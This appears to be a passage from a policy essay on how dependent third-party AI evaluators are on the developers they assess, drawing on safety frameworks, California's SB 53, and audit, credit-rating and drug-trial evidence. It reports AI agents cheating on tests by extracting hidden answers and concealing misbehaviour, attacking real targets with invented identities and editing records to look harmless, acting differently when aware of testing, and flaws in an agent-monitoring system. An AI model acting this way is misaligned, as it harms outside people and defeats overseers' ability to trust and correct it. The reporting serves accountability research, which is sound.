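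The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion. For example, if one company scores 80 on thresholds and 20 on auditing, and another scores the reverse, each averages 50, but a company that copied the stronger practice in each area would score 80. For the twelve frameworks, this "peer ceiling" was 54 per cent, three times the median score.

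| Area | Median | Best existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |

A company can't easily call a commitment impractical when a competitor has already made it. But combining twelve companies' best commitments might be expensive, and some might not fit together. The study also scored what companies had written, so it may have missed good practices that weren't written down and given credit for promises that weren't kept.

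Most companies used vague phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, which makes it hard for an evaluator to find that a company has broken its commitments. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Several also measured their risk relative to that of competitors, so if all of them lowered their standards together, each could still claim to be no worse than the rest.

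The study has a small conflict of interest of its own. It scores companies against criteria based on a framework published earlier in 2025 by Siméon Campos and others, and Campos is also one of the study's authors. The researchers published their reasoning for all 780 scores, so critics can dispute each one.

### The Forum and the committees

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is funded by its member companies and publishes guidance on implementing safety frameworks. Its August 2025 report on third-party assessment gives good advice on method, such as rerunning tests whose results fall close to a threshold and watching for arguments that treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

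The Forum leaves nearly every decision about using this advice to the developer. A developer can choose whether to bring in outsiders, when, for what purpose and in how much depth. It also decides which model version and documents they see, and the Forum recommends giving "only the minimum information necessary". The guidance includes no right to publish and no rule about who pays. The Forum says it is describing its members' practices because no agreed standards exist, and it lists funding and the sharing of findings among the unsolved problems.

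The Forum suggests that a limited outside check may be enough for a model far from a dangerous capability threshold, while a model close to one might also need outsiders to test it with their own methods. This advice is circular because the developer's own staff normally judge how close the model is. A company that underestimates its model's capabilities in good faith could therefore order only a limited check when a thorough one is needed.

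Developers also help to write standards in larger groups. NIST's AI consortium started in February 2024 with more than 200 members, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, to help the agency develop guidelines for testing. MLCommons, an engineering association whose members include Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, produces a benchmark called AILuminate, which grades chatbots on how often they give harmful answers, partly by comparison with existing models. Both groups also include universities and smaller companies, so no single developer can dictate the result. But the large developers can send more engineers to meetings than a university can, and all of them would prefer a test that is cheap to run and that their own models can pass.

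### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, gives company-written frameworks legal force by requiring large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. Stelling and colleagues explain that the state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. At its rate of sales in the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every 16 minutes.

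California can now fine a developer that ignores its published policy. But this penalty applies only to commitments the developer has made, so the law rewards cautious drafting. Detailed, ambitious commitments give the state more to enforce than a promise to act "as appropriate". A developer can also revise its policy, provided that it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

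Anthropic handles its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. It says this is because its Responsible Scaling Policy concentrates on the worst risks and does not try to cover every legal obligation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised the compliance framework as weaker than the scaling policy, with no binding provisions on the models Anthropic uses internally. If California enforces only the compliance framework, Anthropic may not face fines for violating the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is the document people quote when they praise or criticise the company.

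Developers also try to shape legislation. A leaked Anthropic draft of a federal bill would have overridden a significant part of state law, and thezvi thought it stronger than a competing bill in some respects and weaker in others. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed five elements for federal legislation, including audits, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. It recommended waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, but Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. A company that asks for stricter rules than it follows is not lobbying for leniency, but it would still have an advantage over competitors if the final law resembled its existing practice.

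### METR reviews a system it helped to invent

METR has a self-review problem like that of Chloe, the hypothetical evaluator who helped draft a developer's framework and then reviewed the company's safety work. In its first safety policy, published in 2023, Anthropic credited METR (then called ARC Evals) with originating the general approach and helping to design the company's tests for autonomous abilities. METR has since advised other companies on their frameworks, and it now reviews risk reports that Anthropic writes under the policy.

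As with Chloe, the conflict is serious if METR has to judge whether a threshold it helped to choose is strict enough. METR might also be reluctant to conclude that company-written frameworks are a poor way to control AI, because it has done so much to promote them. However, Anthropic has since heavily rewritten its policy, and METR may judge the new version harshly if Anthropic dropped its ideas.

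Under its July 2026 policy, Anthropic excludes reviewing organisations with a financial interest in the company, and individual reviewers who have such an interest or have family members, partners or housemates there. It also wants reviewers whose success does not depend entirely on work for AI developers. The policy does not list having helped to write it as a conflict. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment on the report's information, reasoning, claims and redactions, and to recommend ways of reducing risk. It does not specifically ask them whether the thresholds are right, though they may raise other concerns.

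METR has criticised Anthropic's work under the policy several times. In March 2026, METR (2026) found weaknesses in the reasoning in several parts of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. In its later review of the February risk report, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. This objection is close to a criticism of the test itself, because Anthropic had been asking whether Claude could replace a researcher.

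In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. These reviews make it hard to argue that METR protects whatever Anthropic produces under the policy. But they mostly concern how Anthropic applied its standards, so they are weaker evidence of how METR would judge a clause it had drafted itself.

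METR, UK AISI and the Frontier Model Forum have each published comparisons of what companies' frameworks contain, but Stelling and colleagues note that none of the three gave scores. Scores have come from groups such as SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues did their study, and the Future of Life Institute. Describing frameworks is useful, and an evaluator may have good reasons not to rank companies, but a company with a weak policy would find a description easier to accept than a low score.

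### Shared software and AI graders

Evaluators and developers also share testing tools. UK AISI released its testing software, Inspect, for free in 2024, and METR and several developers now use it too. A tester supplies the tasks, a way of prompting the model and a method of scoring, and Inspect runs the test and records each step. Sharing the software makes results easier to compare and repeat, and anyone can check the public code for mistakes. But an unnoticed mistake, such as a default setting that stops agents too early, could lead several evaluators to underestimate the same model's abilities.

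Developers also supply some of the tools. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, which uses one AI model to play the user and a second to score how the tested model behaves, for instance whether it deceives or flatters the user. UK AISI used an early version in its own testing. Other evaluators can change the scenarios and the scoring rather than accept Anthropic's choices. Even without cheating, Anthropic's model Claude may have an advantage on the standard version, because Anthropic can run the tool throughout development and fix the problems it finds.

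The choice of AI grader matters for a similar reason. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in 2024 that some language models could recognise their own writing and tended to rate it more highly. If two models each gave 100 harmful answers, and a grader missed 10 from a competitor's model but 20 from a model in its own family, the published counts would be 90 for the competitor and 80 for the grader's family. An evaluator can check for this bias by using graders from different companies and having people read a sample of the answers.

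### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models in the summer of 2025, and both relaxed some of their models' usual safeguards for the tests. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o3, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with harmful requests, but that o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models in many tests. OpenAI found that Claude refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one set of factual tests, while OpenAI's models answered more but also got more wrong.

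Whether the 70 per cent figure is a fault depends on the scoring. A test that rewards correct answers and ignores mistakes would favour OpenAI's models, while one that penalises mistakes heavily would favour Claude. Each company had developed its tests while working on its own models, and OpenAI warned against treating the results as an exact comparison. The exercise was still valuable because each company's models faced tests that the company had not designed, and a developer using its own tests can easily miss faults it never thought to look for.

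### Who else could have written the standards?

Defenders of industry involvement argue that outsiders could not have written usable standards in 2023 because few people outside the developers knew how to draw out a model's abilities or which safeguards would work. Anthropic says its policy led it to build better filters against biological and chemical misuse, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. California, New York and the European Union (through its Code of Practice) then required developers to have frameworks. Without these frameworks to draw on, legislators might have written rules that nobody knew how to follow.

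The scores of the twelve frameworks suggest that this argument applies more to risk analysis than to governance. Even the best existing practice scored only 39 per cent on risk analysis, where the science is young and developers know things that outsiders do not. The best practice scored 75 per cent on governance, which other industries worked out long ago, but the median company scored only 20 per cent, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Writing a rule on internal audit takes no special knowledge of AI, so outsiders could have written one for the companies.

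## Whether dependence changes what evaluators report

Developers influence evaluators' access, some of their income, their career prospects and the standards they apply. None of this would matter much to the public if evaluators wrote the same reports they would have written otherwise. The argument that their reports do change has five premises:

1. Evaluators need something that developers can withhold.
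2. Developers gain from favourable findings.
3. Evaluators have room for judgement.
4. Dependence shifts that judgement in the developers' favour.
5. Readers cannot detect or correct the shift.

### How well the premises hold up

Evaluators' need for access is well documented. For example, UK AISI can switch off the filters that stop a model from helping with cyberattacks, but only because it is a "trusted testing partner" (UK AISI, *Incident Report*, August 2026). The main objection is that developers need evaluators too, which gives evaluators some bargaining power, because shutting one out after a bad report would look suspicious.

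The view that developers gain from favourable findings is mostly inferred from their commercial position, and some people think alarming findings can help them more. After UK AISI disclosed that AI agents had attacked real targets during its tests, some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the models' power, according to the legal news service Out-Law. This suspicion makes some sense for findings about ability, since a customer may want a model that is good at finding security flaws, but much less for findings about control, since few customers want an agent that ignores its limits. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer quoted in SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, warned that companies using such incidents for marketing were "playing with fire" because prosecutors might take an interest.

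METR's June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much room for judgement an evaluator can have. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and METR got very different results depending on how it treated those attempts.

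| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

An evaluator can limit its discretion by fixing the method in advance, and METR's usual rule would have produced a single answer. METR did not trust that answer either, and declined to call any of the three a robust measurement. It still had to tell readers whether the model was dangerous, and it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It based this conclusion partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had given it.

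There is little direct evidence that dependence changes AI evaluators' judgement. METR has admitted that its need for good working relationships with companies affected what it emphasised and some of what it left out, though not its conclusions. One objection is that concern for reputation counteracts the effect of dependence, since an evaluator caught softening its findings would lose donors, recruits and readers. Auditors and credit-rating agencies also had reputations to protect, so their record is a reasonable test of that objection.

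Brundage and colleagues observe that readers can rarely tell from public information whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings. Outsiders can repeat some tests once a model is on sale, which should expose a badly wrong claim about its abilities. But they cannot repeat a review of internal documents or test a model that the company never releases.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest test of whether dependence shifts judgement is a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

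Since 1996, Gujarat has required many heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the plant's air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor. As safeguards, a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000. So auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

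The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 under the existing system and changed four things for the other 233, which they had chosen at random:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- They paid auditors from a central pool. In the first year, every auditor received 45,000 rupees per plant whatever the report said.
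- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, without warning and typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to plants under the old system, where the auditors were not expecting them. Auditors there had reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges' readings.

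Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this share by roughly 80 per cent, to about 5 per cent. Some dishonesty remained, since suspiciously many of the auditors' readings still fell just below the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (9 in the first year and 15 in the second). When the researchers compared each firm only with itself, firms were still 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system. The improvement therefore did not come from attracting more honest firms.

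Plants under the new system responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Part of the estimated reduction comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11, though the researchers had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

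### What the experiment cannot separate

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, and their sample was too small to test each one individually, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They also doubt that some would work alone. If plants still chose their auditors, for example, the threat of re-checks would have to outweigh the value to auditors of a reputation for leniency. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

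Some suggestive evidence comes from outside the randomised comparison. Reported pollution under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had a separate effect. Auditors who had recently been re-checked also reported more accurately at plants under the old system, perhaps because they now expected re-checks there too.

The package nearly doubled the average fee, so some of the improvement may have come from giving auditors enough money to do the work. The experiment is therefore very good evidence that the terms of an audit affect its honesty, but weaker evidence about how much of the earlier dishonesty came from fear of losing a client.

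The comparison with AI is strongest for the audit firms in Gujarat that worked under both systems. These firms changed their reports when their terms changed, which weakens the argument, often made in defence of evaluators, that their staff have integrity. AI evaluators also work near thresholds, where a small change in judgement can change the conclusion, and developers usually choose who tests their models.

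The comparison also fails in other ways. Gujarat's auditors competed on price for clients who wanted a cheap pass, and they reported to a regulator that gave most audits only a cursory look. METR takes no fees from developers and publishes under its own name, while taxpayers fund UK AISI's testing. Apollo Research, which charges developers for its work, is closer to Gujarat's auditors. The plants also had more to fear from honest reports than an AI developer does, because the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment.

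The re-checks would also be hard to copy for AI models. Two competent teams measuring the same chimney ten days apart should get similar numbers, but two teams testing the same AI model may disagree because one tried harder to draw out its abilities. METR got three very different answers from one set of data. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries.

### Credit ratings

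Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. The two largest agencies used to charge investors for ratings, but in the early 1970s they began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's switched first, and Standard & Poor's followed for corporate bonds in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after Standard & Poor's switched. While Standard & Poor's still charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds that were expected to bring in higher fees or had lower credit quality, where the agency had most to gain from leniency.

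Later research points the same way. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Strobl and Xia, who compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors and found a wider gap between their ratings where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. They also cite Griffin and Tang, who compared two teams at one agency that rated collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them. In a separate 2012 study of 916 of these bundles, Griffin and Tang found that before April 2007, 91.2 per cent of those with the top AAA rating met only the agency's own standard for the next grade down.

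The agencies' reputations were worth a great deal of money, and investors could see every rating. This makes it harder to argue that reputation alone will keep an AI evaluator honest. But the agencies made their profits from fees paid by issuers, who could shop around for the best rating, whereas METR gains no revenue from a favourable report.

In one respect, AI evaluators may face less discipline than the rating agencies did, because their mistakes are harder to detect. Bonds default often enough for researchers to check thousands of ratings against outcomes. But an evaluator who wrongly says that a model poses little catastrophic risk will usually appear right, because a catastrophe is unlikely even when the risk is moderate.

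### Drug trials

The largest body of evidence comes from medicine. In 2012 the Cochrane Collaboration, which produces systematic reviews of medical research, combined 48 studies comparing industry-funded research with other research. Industry-funded studies were 1.32 times as likely as other studies to report a positive outcome (95 per cent confidence interval 1.21 to 1.44), according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*. If 50 of every 100 independently funded studies were positive, about 66 of every 100 industry-funded ones would be.

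A 2017 update of the 2012 review covered 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials and found similar results, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The evidence on side effects is less settled. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes that sponsored studies were less likely to find harms in the 2012 review, but the 2017 estimate was too uncertain to confirm this. The pattern also varies between fields. Of 11 studies of surgical research, five found a link between sponsorship and positive results and six did not.

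The amount of industry involvement may matter too. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor's product in 92.1 per cent of trials funded only by industry and 80.1 per cent of those with mixed funding. The trials were unusually prominent, so the percentages do not describe medical research in general.

This does not prove that money changed anyone's judgement, because funding was not assigned at random and companies may pay for trials mainly when they already expect a drug to work. But the Cochrane reviewers found that the industry-funded trials were not more prone to bias in their methods, and one possible explanation for their better results was that their authors drew conclusions the data did not justify. An AI evaluator could similarly run every test properly and still introduce bias when summarising the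 results.

The closest AI equivalent of a company-funded drug trial is a developer's report on its own model. METR and UK AISI are more like outside researchers who need the company to supply the drug. The Cochrane results are therefore a good reason to want outside evaluation, but only indirect evidence that outside evaluators favour developers.

### The record of unfavourable findings

Evaluators have published plenty of findings that developers would not have chosen to advertise.

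| Date | Evaluator | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | CAISI | Security flaws allowed an attack on ChatGPT Agent that worked about half the time |
| May 2026 | METR | Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research |
| June 2026 | METR | GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software |
| August 2026 | UK AISI | Anthropic and OpenAI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations |
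| October 2026 | UK AISI | Claude Mythos 5 often went ahead with attacks that it said would harm real people |
| October 2026 | METR, with a Redwood Research employee | OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents had several new vulnerabilities |
| November 2026 | METR | Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold |

In August, UK AISI reported on a cyberattack exercise that it had run 122 times with seven models in late July. In 10 of those runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real targets on the internet. This happened in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. These rates are a poor guide to how often such behaviour happens, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent, which also left messages that later agents found and used.

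That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI blamed its own set-up as well as the models. It had left the internet open, switched off the developers' cyber filters and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise appear impossible to solve within its scope. The institute also had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran.

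The report is good evidence that UK AISI will publish findings that embarrass companies it depends on for access, though weaker than it first appears because the institute could hardly have kept the incident secret. The software's maintainer had seen the malicious code, and GitHub, which hosted it, had to help remove what the agents left behind. Anthropic and OpenAI had also recently reported incidents of their own, so the news was less damaging than it would have been a year earlier.

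UK AISI was also reviewing its own conduct, so it had a reason to emphasise the models' behaviour over its own mistakes. It sensibly planned an independent review by METR, but METR lists UK AISI among its financial supporters. A reviewer with no such tie would be more convincing.

The follow-up is better evidence of independence. UK AISI (2026) chose to investigate the model's behaviour further and published the results on 23 October, shortly before Anthropic's stock-market listing. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated versions of the original exercise, Mythos 5 often justified an attack by reasoning, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

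The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that researchers repeatedly changed Mythos 5's notes to make clear that its target was a real person unconnected to the test, but its rate of attack did not fall. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5.

Anthropic published its own analysis on the same day. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of runs, compared with between 0 and 13 per cent for three other models. UK AISI therefore took little risk in calling Mythos 5 unusually aggressive, since Anthropic agreed. The two disagreed about why newer models behaved better. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts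 to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) describes the dispute as being over whether the cause was improved training or the models' awareness of being tested. The second explanation would be much worse for a company hoping to reassure customers about its latest models, so this disagreement is better evidence about UK AISI's independence than the findings on which both sides agreed.

A sceptic might find one judgement in METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol too generous. METR noted that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but took some reassurance from how openly it did so. METR reasoned that if OpenAI's monitoring could detect these faults, it would probably detect more serious ones too. It added that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to hide it. The argument has some merit, but an evaluator using it can take comfort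 from bad behaviour. METR did set out its reasoning in full, so readers can assess it and reject it if they disagree.

### Whether findings have changed releases

An evaluator's criticism may have no effect on what a company releases. The clearest effects so far have been smaller changes. OpenAI quickly fixed the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, and Anthropic revised two risk reports during METR's reviews.

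For the Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR (2026) reviewed both the February version and a revision it received in March. Its criticism of the original was fairly mild. It found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly but should have done more analysis in places. METR also published two reviews of Anthropic's wider February risk report and recommended that readers use the first, which assessed the report as originally submitted. Publishing both reviews lets readers see what changed during the review process, and METR kept its main criticism in the updated one.

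Two larger restrictions in June 2026 came from the US government. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government asked it to, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). The government had seen the company's plans and the models' capabilities beforehand. Export controls also forced Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Kumari attributes the controls to national security concerns. Neither account cites a finding by CAISI or any other evaluator as a reason, though CAISI may have advised the government privately.

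METR published its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol on the day the limited release began. OpenAI could have acted on METR's concerns before then, but the public could not have used the report to argue for a delay. It would be unfair to judge evaluators by how many launches they stop. METR, for example, did not think GPT-5.6 Sol had crossed OpenAI's most serious threshold for AI that improves itself, so it had no obvious reason to ask for a delay on those grounds.

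The best-documented case of unpublished results involves a government rather than a developer. Wired reported in August 2025 that NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, had never published a report on an October 2024 exercise in which outside researchers attacked several AI systems, including one of Meta's Llama models. The researchers found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave. People involved told Wired that NIST held back several AI documents for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. If they are right, officials withheld the findings without being ordered to. Evaluators that depend on a developer could likewise withhold findings for fear of clashing with it, and this would leave just as little evidence.

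### What published criticism leaves out

UK AISI and METR have published reports that an evaluator crudely captured by developers would not publish. METR released two of its critical reports even though the company concerned could have blocked them.

Readers can learn little from a critical report about what the evaluator left out. If one evaluator finds ten serious faults and publishes six, and another finds six and publishes them all, counting their critical reports won't show which one withheld findings. The first may even seem braver if its six published findings are more dramatic.

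The omissions could also follow a pattern. An evaluator that wants to stay on good terms with a company will find it easiest to publish faults that the company has already fixed or admitted. It may hesitate to publish one that the company disputes or that would justify delaying a launch. Evaluators that quietly stop working with a company could distort the record further.

In Gujarat, the researchers could measure omissions and false reports because someone else had tested the same chimneys. A rough substitute would be to compare METR's reports under stricter and looser publication terms, like comparing audit firms that worked under both systems. This comparison wouldn't settle much, because there are too few reports and they cover different models and questions. The claim that dependence shifts AI evaluators' conclusions remains an inference from other industries, supported by METR's admission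 about emphasis and omissions.

### CAISI and Chinese models

An evaluator can also have reasons to be too harsh. CAISI needs American companies' cooperation, but it can test the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models without DeepSeek's help because anyone can download them. CAISI's parent department also wants American AI to win customers abroad.

In September 2025, CAISI published the results of 19 sets of tests comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. When testers used a common jailbreaking method, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist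 Party narratives more often than the American models did.

These are legitimate things to test, and the differences are too large to attribute to wording. But CAISI also reported that one American model cost 35 per cent less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, which is more useful for selling models than for assessing their safety. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that American AI dominates. Accountants would call this an advocacy threat, the risk that promoting a client's or employer's interests compromises objectivity.

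The choice of questions could bias an evaluation even if every measurement is right. A test for Chinese government propaganda will favour American models, so a fair comparison would also look for political slants that American developers might introduce.

Outsiders can check CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek for bias more easily than they can check most AI evaluations. Anyone with enough computing power can download the DeepSeek models and repeat the public tests, though not the ones CAISI keeps private. By contrast, only Anthropic and its chosen evaluators can test an unreleased Claude model.

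## Ways to make evaluators more independent

Proposals to make evaluators more independent differ in how much control they take away from developers. The mildest would only require the evaluator to disclose that the developer chose it, decided what it could see and, in some cases, paid it. The strongest would give all of those decisions to someone else.

### Disclosure and the AEF-1 standard

Eight organisations, including METR, Transluce, the research institute RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues. SecureBio helped to write the Forum's first standard, AEF-1, and has explained how it applies the standard.

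*Access and resources.* SecureBio tests a version of the model as close as possible to the one customers will get, with the same tools and safeguards. It also asks for a version without safety filters or safety training. It tells readers which versions it received and whether any were inadequate for testing. The developer can still refuse to provide a version, but readers will know what the evaluator lacked.

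*Conflicts of interest.* Payment must not depend on the results, and no developer may control the evaluator's work through money or management. SecureBio discloses which companies it asks to cover its costs and which it takes no money from. The clause allows fees, so an evaluator can fully comply and still worry about its next contract.

Analytic autonomy means that the evaluator chooses its methods and controls the analysis and wording of its public report. The developer sees the report before publication and can point out confidential business information.

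An evaluator can report the tests it ran, the software and settings it used, and the results. It can also report how long it had the model and how any limits on its access probably affected its judgement of the risk. Readers can then tell whether a low score followed two months of work or nine days.

The evaluator may withhold trade secrets and dangerous details, such as the steps for making a toxin. A developer may not use this exception to hide a poor result, and the evaluator must say whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

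SecureBio also keeps some test questions private and compares each model's score on them with its score on the shared questions. A model that does much better on the shared questions may have seen them in training. FrontierMath lacked this protection when OpenAI announced its record score on that benchmark.

The standard governs what goes into a report, but it cannot guarantee that a report is published. In October 2026 Anthropic placed SecureBio in its lowest tier of evaluators, whose members need the company's approval to publish. If Anthropic refused approval, SecureBio could follow its rule against hiding unfavourable findings in a report only by publishing no report.

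Following AEF-1 takes little more than the time needed to write things down, which helps explain why evaluators support it. But it does little to reduce their dependence, since an evaluator that discloses its free tokens still needs them. Many reports don't meet even this standard. *Audit Cards* (2025), which proposes a standard form for describing the circumstances of a test, found that most evaluation reports left out conflicts of interest and the evaluator's level of access.

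### Professional rules for auditors

Disclosure leaves readers to decide how much a conflict matters. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed an auditing industry in which some conflicts would be forbidden outright, as they are in accounting.

The lead auditor could not own shares in the company under audit and would have to disclose indirect holdings, such as those held through a fund. The rest of the team would only have to disclose their shares, because so many experts own some that a complete ban might leave too few people to do the work. Anna, the invented tester with a year's salary in shares, could therefore take part in the audit but not lead it.

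People would have to wait before moving from a developer to an auditor or the reverse. Where a long wait would exclude too many experts, a developer's recent employee could work for the auditor as a subcontractor on a narrow technical task. An audit firm might abuse this by crediting the former employee's work to an independent person. The paper accepts that risk and suggests that lead auditors sign their findings, a rule that has improved results in financial auditing.

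Audit firms would also keep auditing separate from consulting and avoid relying on one client. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. If all clients paid the same, a firm would need at least seven to keep each below 15 per cent, and eleven to keep each below 10. There are barely that many frontier developers, so the paper suggests AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could find other customers.

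How strict the rules are would depend on how much confidence an audit is supposed to give. The paper defines four "AI Assurance Levels".

| Level | Length and access | What the auditor could still miss | Who may do it | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one model and a few internal documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | One evaluator, with ordinary conflict disclosures | $300,000–$600,000 |
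| 2, moderate | Months; also internal safety arguments, samples of logs and staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | Accredited evaluators, with waiting periods, varied income and published terms | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years; every model, including its internal workings, and any decision or document | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring, or several parties in collusion | Several accredited auditors, whom someone other than the developer pays | Several million dollars a year |
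| 4, very high | Continuous; also surprise inspections and checks on the hardware | Completely new ways to cheat | Accredited auditors, probably with governments involved | Several million dollars a year |

At the first level, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At the third, the auditor could conclude that the company had not secretly carried out a large training run. The paper describes its cost estimates as very rough. It calls the third level very difficult at present and the fourth infeasible.

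It recommends the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as an early goal for the leading companies. Developers don't have to stop paying until the third level, so they could still pay for nearly every audit that anyone can currently do. This is somewhat backward, since an auditor's wish to please the company could do the most harm in a short audit, which relies most heavily on what the company says. However, strict rules for cheap audits might mean that few take place.

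The paper treats payment as urgent and wants progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Its appendix lists possible sources of payment: insurers, a regulator-run fund, business customers in sensitive industries, a levy on the whole AI industry, and mixtures of these. It favours giving particular attention to insurers and regulators, but recommends no single model because there is little evidence about how well each works.

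Professional rules do less to improve access. The paper suggests that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can. This would help because developers usually face no consequences now for withholding a document.

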